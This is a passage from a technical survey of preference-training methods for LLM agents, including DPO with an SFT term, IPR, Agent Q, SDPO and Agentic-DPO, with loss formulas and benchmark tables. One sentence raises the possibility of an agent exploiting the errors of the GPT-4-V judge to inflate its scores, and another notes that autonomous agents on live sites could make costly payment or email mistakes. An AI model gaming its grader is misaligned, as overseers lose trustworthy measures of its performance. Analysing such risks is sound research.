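$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

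where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the winner's and loser's tokens. They ranked the pairs in a dataset of chat responses by this score and trained on groups of 512. Winners in the highest-scoring group lost the most probability, while those in the lowest-scoring group gained some. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall. High scores often came from pairs with a longer loser, since a longer loser adds more terms to $H_l$. This may be part of the reason why long losers caused so much trouble for Shi and colleagues and for Ma and colleagues.

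A pair of trajectories that differs only at the mistake isolates the mistake, but it may also carry the greatest risk of displacement, in which the winner's probability falls along with the loser's. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to pairs of chat responses whose ratings differ clearly, then SFT to the winners of the remaining pairs. This worked better than applying DPO to all pairs. A shopping agent trained this way would imitate a purchase that earned 1.0 without contrasting it with a similar one that earned 0.8. That avoids displacement but gives up the comparison that shows which click was missing from the worse purchase.

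### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when training makes both the winner and the loser less likely, other outputs become more likely. Razin and colleagues showed a severe case by training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer the single-token answer "No" to "Never" on one prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. On most prompts both the winner and the loser were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

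*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more general pattern called the squeezing effect. When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected output, most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the rejected output is improbable, so it grows as training makes rejected outputs less likely.

Agents are more exposed to this than chatbots. A chatbot can phrase a good answer in many ways, but on the lamp's product page only a few clicks are valid, and fewer are useful. Suppose the agent originally gave each of the expert's five actions a probability of 0.9. A log-ratio of −5, spread evenly over the five actions, cuts each to 0.33, and the probability of doing something else rises from 0.10 to 0.67 at every step. Some of that added probability is harmless, because the agent may write the same search in other words or reason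 differently before the same click. But some may go to strings that the environment can't read. A malformed action wastes a turn or ends the attempt. If 2% of actions are malformed, 10% of five-action attempts and 25% of fourteen-action attempts contain at least one.

According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups found that DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that correct responses also lose probability in search agents trained with GRPO rather than DPO, and that training eventually collapses.

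### The SFT term

The usual remedy is to add an imitation loss on the winners:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{|e_w|}\right],$$

where $|e_w|$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in the winner and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the term. The model can no longer reduce the loss for free by letting both trajectories become less likely.

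Several groups proposed such a term in 2024, and this version comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled up to 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows test accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH) after one round of training.

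| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on winners | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on winners, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, adding the term to DPO raises the score by 11.3 points. Running SFT before DPO does not replace the term, because it scored below SFT alone on both mathematics benchmarks. SFT alone is also insufficient. It raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, because the two are so similar.

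The drop in the winners' probability explains only part of these results. On GSM8K, the winners became less likely under plain DPO, and their probability fell more steeply when the model had already been trained on them with SFT, as expected from the KL argument. On MATH, their probability rose slightly, yet plain DPO still gained nothing, while adding the SFT term gained 5.3 points. Preventing the drop may not be enough when the model rarely produces a correct solution and needs to learn to produce more.

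The weight $\alpha$ is hard to compare across papers because some average the imitation (SFT) loss over tokens and others sum it. For a winning trajectory with 500 action tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO starts training by pushing up each token's log-probability with a coefficient of 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the averaged SFT loss adds 0.002 per token, which is 1/25 of DPO's coefficient, while the summed loss adds 1, which is 20 times DPO's coefficient. TRL, an open-source training library, can combine the two losses, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a weight of 1.0 for each. A developer who copies such a setting should check whether the code averages or sums the SFT loss.

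The term also needs the same mask as the DPO loss. If the term covers the environment's observations, the agent learns to write search results and confirmation pages itself instead of calling the tool and reading the reply. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the training loss falls smoothly while this happens.

### DPO-Positive and data filtering

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes the winner only when it falls below its starting probability. As *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) sets out, the penalty goes inside the DPO comparison:

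$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(e_w) - \rho_\theta(e_l) - \alpha \max(0,\, -\rho_\theta(e_w))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Pal and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 500. With $\alpha = 5$, the pair at +4 and −6 still has a loss of 0.313, because its winner has become more likely. For the pair at −5 and −25, the penalty is 25, which turns the gap of 20 into −5 and raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.974, above the 0.693 at which training began.

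Once the winner is at least as likely as under the reference model, DPO-Positive adds no penalty, but the SFT term keeps training the agent to imitate the winner. This is desirable if the winner is an expert trajectory. It is less desirable if both trajectories failed and the winner only came closer to success, as can happen in LiteCoder-Terminal's pairs.

Choosing better pairs can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling. Razin and colleagues raised it further by training with ordinary DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. An agent developer with a few hundred pairs could hardly discard 95% of them.

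### What the SFT term does for agents

Pang and colleagues generated nearly all their winners with the model they were training, and say it is unclear whether the term is needed when winners come from another source. Two agent methods with expert winners help answer this. IPR, from *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, extends ETO by also comparing individual steps. Its tests include InterCodeSQL, where the agent queries a database. Agentic-DPO, by Chen and Yuille, compares single actions. The table shows average reward (multiplied by 100) for IPR and accuracy in percent for Agentic-DPO.

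| Method and test | After initial SFT | Preference training without SFT term | With SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPR, WebShop | 60.2 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| IPR, InterCodeSQL | 54.9 | 31.7 | 61.3 |
| IPR, ALFWorld unseen | 67.2 | 64.9 | 74.7 |
| Agentic-DPO, StableToolBench, Qwen3.5-2B | 83.4 | 72.5 | 90.9 |
| Agentic-DPO, StableToolBench, Gemma3-4B | 72.4 | 62.5 | 76.5 |

In four of the five rows, preference training without the term left the agent worse than it was after SFT. The largest drop is on InterCodeSQL, where an action can be any SQL query. WebShop has only eight types of action and ALFWorld thirteen, so an agent that drifts from the expert's behaviour has fewer ways to go wrong. Even so, Agentic-DPO depends more on its initial SFT, and it scored zero without it.

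These ablations don't show that every agent needs the term. ETO doesn't use it, yet still raised InterCodeSQL from 54.9 to 57.2 and WebShop to 67.4 with the same base model. The difference may be due to IPR's learning rate, which was between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 10 to 50 times as high as ETO's. The ablation removed the term but apparently kept settings chosen for the complete method, and a lower learning rate might have avoided much of the damage.

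Chen and Yuille also prove that the gradients of the DPO and SFT losses point in the same direction at the start of training if the losing action is a random sample from the reference policy. Let $q$ be the expert's distribution over actions in some state. With respect to the model's raw action scores, the DPO gradient is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q)$ and the SFT gradient is $\pi_{\text{ref}} - q$. Both losses therefore move probability from the actions the reference policy favors to those the expert favors. The proof doesn't cover later training, and it assumes that the winning action is worth imitating.

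Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *DeLoop*, where the winners are less reliable. Their agent often repeats a tool call and gets the same result. In each pair, the loser is such a repeat and the winner is the first later action in the same attempt that breaks the loop. Nobody checks whether that later action is good, and 82.6% of the pairs come from failed attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B on these pairs and tested it on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a tool-use benchmark.

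| Training | Tasks with a loop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT on winners | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| DPO with SFT term | 27.0% | 21.3% |

Here the SFT term made looping more than four times as common. Success fell by only about 14 tasks, which could be partly chance, but the rise in loops is far too large to be chance. Plain DPO had made the repeated action much less likely and the winner only slightly less likely, so there was little displacement for the SFT term to correct. Instead, the term trained the agent to copy actions whose only known merit was not being repeats. An SFT term therefore suits expert or verified winners much better than winners that are merely preferable to their losers.

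### Beta, learning rate and epochs

A lower $\beta$, a higher learning rate and more epochs all tend to move the model further from the reference policy. For the loss to reach 0.127, the chosen and rejected log-ratios must be 20 apart at $\beta = 0.1$ and 200 apart at $\beta = 0.01$. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so a $\beta$ that suits short actions may not suit whole trajectories.

Published settings vary widely. Pang and colleagues used the same $\beta$ as ETO, 0.1, and a similar learning rate, $7 \times 10^{-7}$. Chen and Yuille set $\beta$ to 0.008 and gave the SFT term a weight of 0.5. These settings make the initial DPO update about ten times smaller than the imitation update, so in effect they train mainly by imitation and use DPO as a correction.

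In *DeLoop*'s comparisons below, each row changes one default setting. The defaults are $\beta = 0.05$, a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, one epoch and no SFT term.

| Setting | Tasks with a loop | Success rate | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Default | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 17.3% | 16.3% | 2.06 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.57 |
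| Learning rate $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 35.3% | 23.7% | 10.33 |
| Learning rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.7% | 19.3% | 1.60 |
| Two epochs | 1.7% | 25.3% | 2.85 |

The highest learning rate almost eliminated loops, but the agent then took only 1.6 steps per task, which left little room for repetition, and it succeeded less often than before training. The same happened with $\beta = 0.01$, and success fell further. Two epochs did little harm to success here, but when Chen and colleagues ran two epochs on a slightly larger set of 9,403 pairs, success fell to 20.7%. One epoch is a sensible starting point, particularly because the squeezing effect grows once the losers are rare.

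### What to monitor during a run

The loss, the margin and the share of correctly ranked pairs all look good when the winner is at −5 and the loser at −25, so a developer has to plot the two log-probabilities separately to see the problem. One early check isn't enough. In the *ACPO* (2026) experiment with a vision-language model, the winner's log-ratio rose at first and began a marked decline only after about 1,000 steps, while the gap between winner and loser kept widening.

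Plotting these values per token and per action also helps, because an average over a trajectory can hide a sharp fall at one decision. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on a small number of outlier tokens. If one of these is the bracket that opens a click command, the agent may fail to produce a valid click even though the trajectory's average has barely changed.

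Log-probabilities on training pairs can't show what the agent will do when it generates its own actions, so a developer should also run saved checkpoints on a few dozen tasks held out from training. Success rates from so few tasks are noisy, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points for 50 tasks. The share of invalid actions is more informative at this scale because each attempt contains several actions. Fifty attempts of five actions give 250 observations, so a rise from zero to 2% would produce about five invalid actions. The same runs also give the average trajectory length. A sudden drop suggests that the agent is giving up or buying too early, and a sudden rise suggests that it is looping.

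A modest fall in the winner's log-probability is acceptable if reward rises and invalid actions stay rare, since the agent may be wording good actions differently. If invalid actions also increase, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate, or add an SFT term if the winners are good enough to copy. Pang and colleagues chose their stopping point by accuracy on 1,000 held-out training problems, then added those problems to the training set and retrained for the same number of steps.

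## Finding the faulty step: pairs for single actions and segments

The trajectory loss does not protect the good actions in a losing trajectory, whereas an SFT term protects those in a winning one. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* gives an example from WebShop in which the instruction asked for a small purple bike tank top for men, with a classic fit, for under 50 dollars. An agent trained with ETO typed a good query but opened the first result, a striped dress shirt. It then selected purple and small, pressed Buy, and received a reward of 0. A second agent typed the same query, opened a tank top, made the same last three clicks, and received a reward of 1.0.

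The agent's only mistake was choosing the wrong product. Trajectory DPO would still make it less likely to select the requested colour and size, because those clicks are part of the losing trajectory. Working out which actions caused a good or bad score is called the credit assignment problem.

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the value of single actions and applied it to actions from successful and failed WebShop attempts. Actions from failed attempts had lower values overall, but the two distributions overlapped. Many failures seem to come from a few destructive actions among otherwise reasonable ones.

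In principle, the trajectory loss could teach the model which steps were faulty from many overlapping pairs. ETO has at most a few thousand pairs, so later methods compare shorter segments instead.

### ETO's comparison of single actions

Song and colleagues themselves tried training on pairs of single actions. They followed an expert trajectory for the first $t-1$ actions, then let the agent choose action $t$ and continue to the end. If the agent's attempt received a lower reward than the expert's, the agent's action $t$ became the rejected action and the expert's became the preferred one. The DPO loss covered only those two actions. The table shows the results on WebShop.

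| Training pairs | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | | 63.1 |
| Single actions | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Single actions | $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Single actions and whole trajectories | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 64.3 |
| Whole trajectories | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 67.4 |

At ETO's standard settings, training on single-action pairs almost destroyed the agent's performance. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ prevented this, but the agent still ended up slightly worse than before. Adding these pairs to whole-trajectory training also lowered the score.

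Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were inaccurate, because a single final reward is a poor measure of one action. In the desk-lamp purchase, for example, the agent's search query was good, but it was labeled the loser of a pair because the final reward was 0.6. The method, which was meant to isolate the mistake, therefore penalizes every action that comes before one.

The errors also always favor the expert's action over the agent's. Suppose the reward is binary, the expert succeeded, and the agent completes the task 60% of the time after a sound action. That action becomes the loser 40% of the time and can never become the winner, because a success only ties with the expert. An action here includes the agent's written reasoning, so a correct click can lose to the expert's identical click if the reasoning before it differs.

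Bad labels may not explain the whole collapse. When a five-action pair reaches a log-ratio gap of 10, each action has contributed about 2. In a single-action pair, one action has to produce the whole gap before the gradient shrinks as much. At the same $\beta$, training therefore pushes that action about five times as far, and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 roughly offsets this. With that change and a lower learning rate, the remaining problem was that the agent learned nothing useful from the pairs.

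### IPR: estimating the value of an action

A better label needs more than one attempt. Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR), the method of *Watch Every Step!*, estimates an action's value by the Monte Carlo method, which means averaging over random samples. Its lead author, Weimin Xiong, is not the Xiong whose work on mathematics agents appears above. IPR starts from an SFT agent and builds its step-level pairs as follows:

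1. Follow an expert trajectory up to step $t$.
2. Let the agent take over and finish the task, always choosing its most probable next token.
3. Estimate the value of the expert's action at step $t$ and of the agent's. After each action, a frozen copy of the SFT agent finishes the task five times at temperature 1.
4. Keep the pair if the expert's action is worth more than the agent's by a set threshold, and the agent's attempt in step 2 also earned less than the expert's.
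5. Make the rest of the expert trajectory the winner and the rest of the agent's attempt the loser.

With $e^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th completed rollout, the estimated value is

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r(u, e^{(i)}).$$

If the action ends the task, its value is simply the outcome reward.

In the lamp purchase, both search queries lead to the right product. Suppose the frozen agent's rollouts average 0.68 after either query, so IPR creates no pair at that step. At the third step, the expert clicks white and the agent presses Buy, which ends the attempt with a reward of 0.6. If the rollouts after clicking white average 0.84, the gap is 0.24 and IPR keeps the pair. The winner is "click white, click 12-inch, press Buy" and the loser is "press Buy". Neither includes the search query.

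IPR's pairs compare continuations rather than single actions. Training on them doesn't penalize good actions before a mistake, but it does penalize good ones after it, such as selecting purple on the page for the wrong shirt.

The full loss adds three terms with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{step DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The trajectory term uses whole attempts, as in ETO, and IPR depends heavily on the SFT term.

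### How reliable are five rollouts?

Suppose a task has a binary reward, and the frozen agent succeeds in four of five rollouts after the expert's action and two of five after the agent's. The estimated values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.4. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{5} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{5}} \approx 0.28.$$

The gap is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. IPR would need 40 rollouts per action to reduce the standard error to 0.1 at these success rates.

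The threshold determines how many chance differences get through, and it is 0.5 for ALFWorld, 0.1 for InterCodeSQL and 0.01 for WebShop. ALFWorld's threshold would reject the pair above because it requires a lead of at least three successes out of five. If two actions are equally good and the frozen agent succeeds half the time after each, the expert's action gains such a lead by chance in about 5% of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.01, a lead of one success is enough, which happens by chance in 38% of comparisons. WebShop's graded rewards change the exact figure, but a threshold so close to zero filters out very little. Requiring the agent's own attempt to score lower as well removes some of these pairs.

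Weimin Xiong and colleagues checked their labels on WebShop against a scoring rule for intermediate pages. The rule gives a page of search results the score of its best product, and a product page the score of its best combination of options. Up to 82% of the pairs had the same order under this rule as under the rollouts. But that test used a threshold of 0.35, and training used 0.01. The training data therefore probably includes many more pairs with nearly equal scores, so its labels may well be less accurate.

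The value also depends on the skill of the frozen SFT agent, because it measures how well that agent does after an action, and more rollouts would not remove this source of error. If the expert goes to the second page of results and the SFT agent cannot continue successfully from there, the expert's good action gets a low value. In the WebShop test, the best labels came from Llama-2-13B, the base model with the highest WebShop score after SFT.

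### IPR's results

The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for Llama-2-7B. Weimin Xiong and colleagues tested the reduced versions of IPR only on the unseen ALFWorld tasks.

| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR without step-level pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | | 70.2 |
| IPR without whole-trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | | 72.4 |
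| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR scores 3.9 points higher than ETO on WebShop and 4.1 higher on InterCodeSQL. On ALFWorld, it completes two or three more tasks than ETO in each test set. The reduced versions of IPR are better evidence that the step-level pairs matter. Removing those pairs lowers scores by 3.3 to 4.9 points, while removing the whole-trajectory pairs lowers them by 1.1 to 2.3. With other base models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B), IPR beats ETO in all six comparisons, by 2.3 to 5.8 points.

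Weimin Xiong and colleagues probably reused scores from the ETO paper, which makes their comparison of IPR with ETO less direct. Their WebShop scores for PPO, RFT and ETO match that paper's to the decimal, as do all their ALFWorld scores for SFT and these three methods. Yet IPR's training sets, with 1,624 WebShop tasks and 2,851 ALFWorld tasks, are about 15% smaller than ETO's. The smaller sets put IPR at a disadvantage, but they also mean that the two methods did not share training settings. On WebShop, IPR's starting agent, trained with SFT, also scores 2.9 points below ETO's.

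The comparison on InterCodeSQL is cleaner because the ETO paper has no scores on that benchmark to reuse. The Llama-2-13B result on WebShop is the most doubtful. IPR scored 72.2, 3.3 points above ETO, but the ETO paper had reported 70.7 for ETO with the same base model, which would reduce the lead to 1.5 points.

The step values also helped reinforcement learning. PPO scored 65.7 on seen ALFWorld tasks when trained on them, compared with 22.1 when trained on outcome rewards, but it still scored lower than IPR.

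Weimin Xiong and colleagues report that IPR takes three times as long to train as ETO. But in their WebShop timings, three rounds of IPR took 5.3 hours and ETO took 2.5 hours, which is closer to twice as long.

### Agent Q: comparing actions in a search tree

IPR searches for mistakes only along the expert's path. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the agent explore on its own, using Monte Carlo tree search. Each node is a web page plus the agent's history, and each branch is an action.

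At a new page, the agent proposes several actions. The same base model, acting as a critic, ranks them by how useful they seem for the task. The search then picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1 + N(h_a)}},$$

where $h$ is the current node, $h_a$ is the node that action $a$ leads to, and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new node, the agent plays on to the end and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Every action on the route then updates its value, which is the average reward of all the rollouts that passed through it.

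To build training pairs, Putta and colleagues combine the average reward with a score based on the critic's ranking:

$$Q = \eta\, Q_{\text{rollouts}} + (1-\eta)\, Q_{\text{ranking}}.$$

Two actions from the same page form a pair if their combined values differ by more than a threshold. The DPO loss covers only those two actions.

Comparing actions from the same state avoids the dispute over the normalising constant, since both actions share $Z(s)$. Averaging over rollouts also reduces the influence of luck. In the example of the two lamp sellers, average rewards correctly favour seller A, whereas pairs of individual purchases favoured seller B. Putta and colleagues prove that DPO on such pairs gives the optimal policy if the preferences follow the optimal policy's values, but the tree only approximates those values from a limited number of rollouts by an imperfect agent.

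Agent Q's WebShop experiment used xLAM-v0.1-r, a model already trained with SFT for agent tasks, with 11,000 training and 1,087 test tasks. The model completed 28.6% of the test tasks at first, 31.3% after RFT and 40.6% after trajectory DPO (37.5% according to a figure caption in the same paper). Agent Q's step-level training added only 0.9 points to the DPO score, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points at this sample size.

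Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to WebShop's short tasks, in which outcome rewards are enough to assign credit. They also report that the DPO agent nearly always chose from the first page of results and rarely went to the next page, which suggests another reason. Pairs can teach an agent to prefer an action only if the search tries that action, and the search chooses from actions the agent itself proposes.

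Searching at test time helped far more than training on step-level pairs. With tree search, the xLAM model completed 48.4% of tasks without that training, and the Agent Q model completed 50.5%. Putta and colleagues compare the Agent Q result with 50.0% for the average person, although the human experts in Yao and colleagues' study did better.

The other experiment used OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking website. Tasks there took 13.9 steps on average, about twice WebShop's 6.8. The base model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and all the preference methods started from the same RFT model, which was trained on 600 successful trajectories.

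| Training | Success rate | With search at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | |
| RFT | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| RFT, then trajectory DPO | 71.8% | |
| RFT, then step-level pairs from rollouts only | 75.2% | |
| RFT, then step-level pairs from rollouts and ranking (Agent Q) | 81.7% | 95.4% |

Agent Q beat trajectory DPO by 9.9 points. About a third of that gain came from valuing actions by rollouts, and the rest came from the critic's ranking. RFT produced the largest single gain, 48.6 points, so most of the improvement from 18.6% to 81.7% needed no preference pairs.

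OpenTable has no built-in reward, so GPT-4-V, a model that can read images, used the final screenshot and action history to check the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had completed the reservation. Human checks showed that it was more accurate than a text-only model. But the same kind of verdict appears to be used for both the training rewards and the test scores, so if an agent exploited GPT-4-V's errors, its test scores would overstate its performance.

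Zhai and colleagues compare the two kinds of pair in a more controlled way. They also build search trees, but use the pairs to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model that scores actions, leaving the agent itself unchanged. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and takes the one with the highest score. With five candidates per step on WebShop, a scorer trained on step-level pairs raised the agent's average reward from 0.30 to 0.61, while one trained on whole-trajectory pairs raised it to 0.50. Step-level pairs also did better with three candidates (0.50 against 0.42) and with seven (0.63 against 0.51). The test set has only 100 tasks, but the lead is large and consistent. So step-level pairs can help even on short tasks, at least when the model only has to score actions and not produce them.

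### Segments of a conversation

Some mistakes span several actions. In a negotiation, a poor opening offer may matter only because of how the agent defends it over the next few turns. SDPO (segment-level direct preference optimization), by Ma and colleagues, therefore compares short segments from two conversations in SOTOPIA.

The agent talks to a copy of itself and to GPT-4o. If it scores below 7 out of 10 on its goal, GPT-4o reads the conversation and picks out a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better. The agent then replays the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best replay beats the original, the replay becomes the winner and the original the loser. GPT-4o then selects the segment of the winner that earned the higher score, and the loser's segment has the same number of turns. The DPO loss covers only these two segments.

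Three of the researchers checked which turn GPT-4o had chosen as faulty in 40 pairs. On average, they judged the choice correct in 68% of cases, ambiguous in 27% and wrong in 5%. Most of the ambiguous choices seemed reasonable, but the researchers could not tell whether they were the best ones.

SDPO checks that the new conversation scores higher than the original, but this is weak evidence that the chosen turn was at fault. If the turn was not at fault and scores varied only by chance, the best of five new conversations would still beat the original five times out of six, ignoring ties. SDPO takes the best of its rollouts, which favours lucky replies from the other speaker, whereas IPR and Agent Q average theirs.

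Ma and colleagues also tried DPO on only the first turn at which the two conversations differ. This gave the agent an average rating of 5.34, between the SFT agent's 5.16 and ETO's 5.45. Single-turn pairs helped here, unlike in ETO's version on WebShop, but whole conversations worked better and segments worked best. SFT on the winners scored 5.17, so nearly all the benefit came from contrasting them with the losers.

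The gain over ETO may have come more from leaving out closing pleasantries than from finding the exact start of the mistake. In the dataset of 1,019 pairs, GPT-4o placed 78% of the faulty turns at the first or third position in the conversation, so there were usually few earlier turns to leave out. It also cut at least two turns from the end of 83% of the pairs.

It is less clear whether GPT-4o needs to choose the length of each segment. When the agent talks to a copy of itself, its goal score is 8.56 with GPT-4o's segments and 8.40 with segments fixed at three turns. But GPT-4o chose three turns for 89% of the pairs, so the two training sets are nearly the same. The scores also come from single test runs.

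Higher-scoring winners did not always produce a better agent. GPT-4-turbo's winning conversations scored higher than the agent's own, but the agent reached a goal score of only 8.11 when trained with them, compared with 8.42 when trained with its own winners. Ma and colleagues found that the agent assigned much lower probability to GPT-4-turbo's segments than to the losing ones, and suggest that this wide gap harmed training.

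*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Hierarchical Preference Learning for tasks with natural stages. The method divides each trajectory into groups of actions that each serve one subtask, then adds up DPO losses for whole trajectories, groups and single actions. In the lamp purchase, finding the product could be one group and choosing its options another. The pair for the second group would contrast "click white, click 12-inch" with skipping both clicks.

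Gao and colleagues report that Hierarchical Preference Learning beats earlier methods that work mainly with whole trajectories or single actions on several benchmarks with long tasks. When they removed each loss in turn, they found that the group loss mattered most. This agrees with SDPO's results, although SDPO looks for one faulty stretch of a trajectory, while Hierarchical Preference Learning splits the whole trajectory by subtask.

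### Agentic-DPO: pairs without running the environment

All these methods have to run every attempt to the end. In July 2026, Chen and Yuille published Agentic-DPO, which instead builds its pairs from expert trajectories alone. At each expert state, the agent proposes four actions, and the method pairs the expert's action with the most probable wrong one. If every valid proposal matches the expert's action, the method skips that state. The agent never carries out the proposed actions, so there are no observations to collect or rewards to compute.

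The method treats an action as wrong unless it uses the same tool and arguments as the expert's action. That is reasonable when a task has only one correct next call, but often there are several. In the lamp example, the expert clicked white before 12-inch. Clicking 12-inch first would also be fine, but the method would make that click the losing action in a pair. IPR would tend to estimate equal values for the two clicks, apart from noise, and drop the pair.

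To explain why it helps to vary the format of the training data, Chen and Yuille describe the log-probability of an action as the sum of a part $G$ that depends on the decision and a part $H$ that depends on the format $\phi$. For an expert action $u^+$ and a wrong action $u^-$, the difference is

$$\big[G(u^+) - G(u^-)\big] + \big[H(\phi, u^+) - H(\phi, u^-)\big].$$

With a single format, the model can widen this difference by changing the second bracket, without making better decisions. If training picks the format at random, the changes to the second bracket should roughly cancel out, while those to the first add up.

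There are four formats, since an action can appear in the ReAct style or as a tagged tool call, with either the original tool names or new ones. For example, the tool that finds a customer by name and postcode can be called "find_user_id_by_name_zip" or "lookup_customer_by_name_zip". The list of available tools changes to match.

Another variation changes the history before the expert's action by inserting a wrong tool call, an error message, and a sentence in which the agent decides to try something else. The correct action stays the same, but the agent now has to choose it after a mistake.

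On the altered StableToolBench tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 85.5% with the full method. The score fell to 75.3% without the format changes and to 78.5% without the inserted mistakes. The method also helped with alterations the agent had not seen in training. In a separate breakdown, accuracy was 89.6% on the two kinds of alteration that resemble the training formats and 86.9% on the seven that do not.

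The main weakness of Agentic-DPO is that the agent never visits the states its own mistakes lead to. It may learn not to open the dress shirt, but it gets no practice at going back after opening it. The inserted mistakes help only partly, because they are random calls to available tools followed by a made-up error, rather than the agent's own mistakes and their real consequences. Chen and Yuille recommend the method for tasks where the expert trajectories already cover the important decisions. It works well on such tasks, and it scored higher than ETO in all their tests.

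### What each method requires

| Method | Where the comparison starts | How it labels the actions | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's single-action variant | Expert's states | Final reward of one attempt | Expert trajectories, resettable environment |
| IPR | Expert's states | Average of five rollouts | Expert trajectories, resettable environment, many rollouts |
| Agent Q | States the agent reaches | Rollouts and a model's ranking | Environment that can go back, many rollouts |
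| SDPO | Faulty turn in the agent's conversation | A model's judgement and the best of five replays | Strong judge, simulated conversation partner |
| Agentic-DPO | Expert's states | Difference from the expert's action | Expert trajectories |

Starting from the middle of a task requires restoring the environment to that point. In a deterministic simulator such as WebShop or ALFWorld, the developer can repeat the earlier actions. A conversation between two language models is even easier to restore, since its state is the text so far. A live website may have changed, and some actions cannot be undone. Putta and colleagues warn that an agent searching on its own could make serious mistakes with payments or emails, and suggest extra safety checks and human involvement for such sites.

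The number of rollouts grows with the length of the task. IPR needs up to 50 runs to check every step of a five-action expert trajectory: one attempt from each of the five steps, five rollouts after each of the agent's actions, and five after each of the expert's first four. A ten-action trajectory needs up to 105. ETO needs one run for either trajectory. Many of IPR's runs start partway through the task and can happen in parallel, which helps explain why the total training time only doubled or tripled.

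A developer who plans to train several agents in the same environment can replace the rollouts with a learned model that predicts their values. Weimin Xiong and colleagues trained one on 70,000 WebShop actions with values from rollouts. With Llama-2-7B as the agent, IPR scored 68.9 using the learned model and 71.3 using rollouts, compared with 67.4 for ETO. With Llama-3-8B, whose actions were not in the learned model's training data, IPR scored 70.6 using the learned model and 72.0 using rollouts, compared with 66.2 for ETO.

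## Repeating the loop: how the data change and when gains stop

After a round of training, the agent makes different mistakes, so a developer can collect new attempts, build new pairs and train again. Most published agents improve for one to four rounds and then level off or get worse.

### What each round renews

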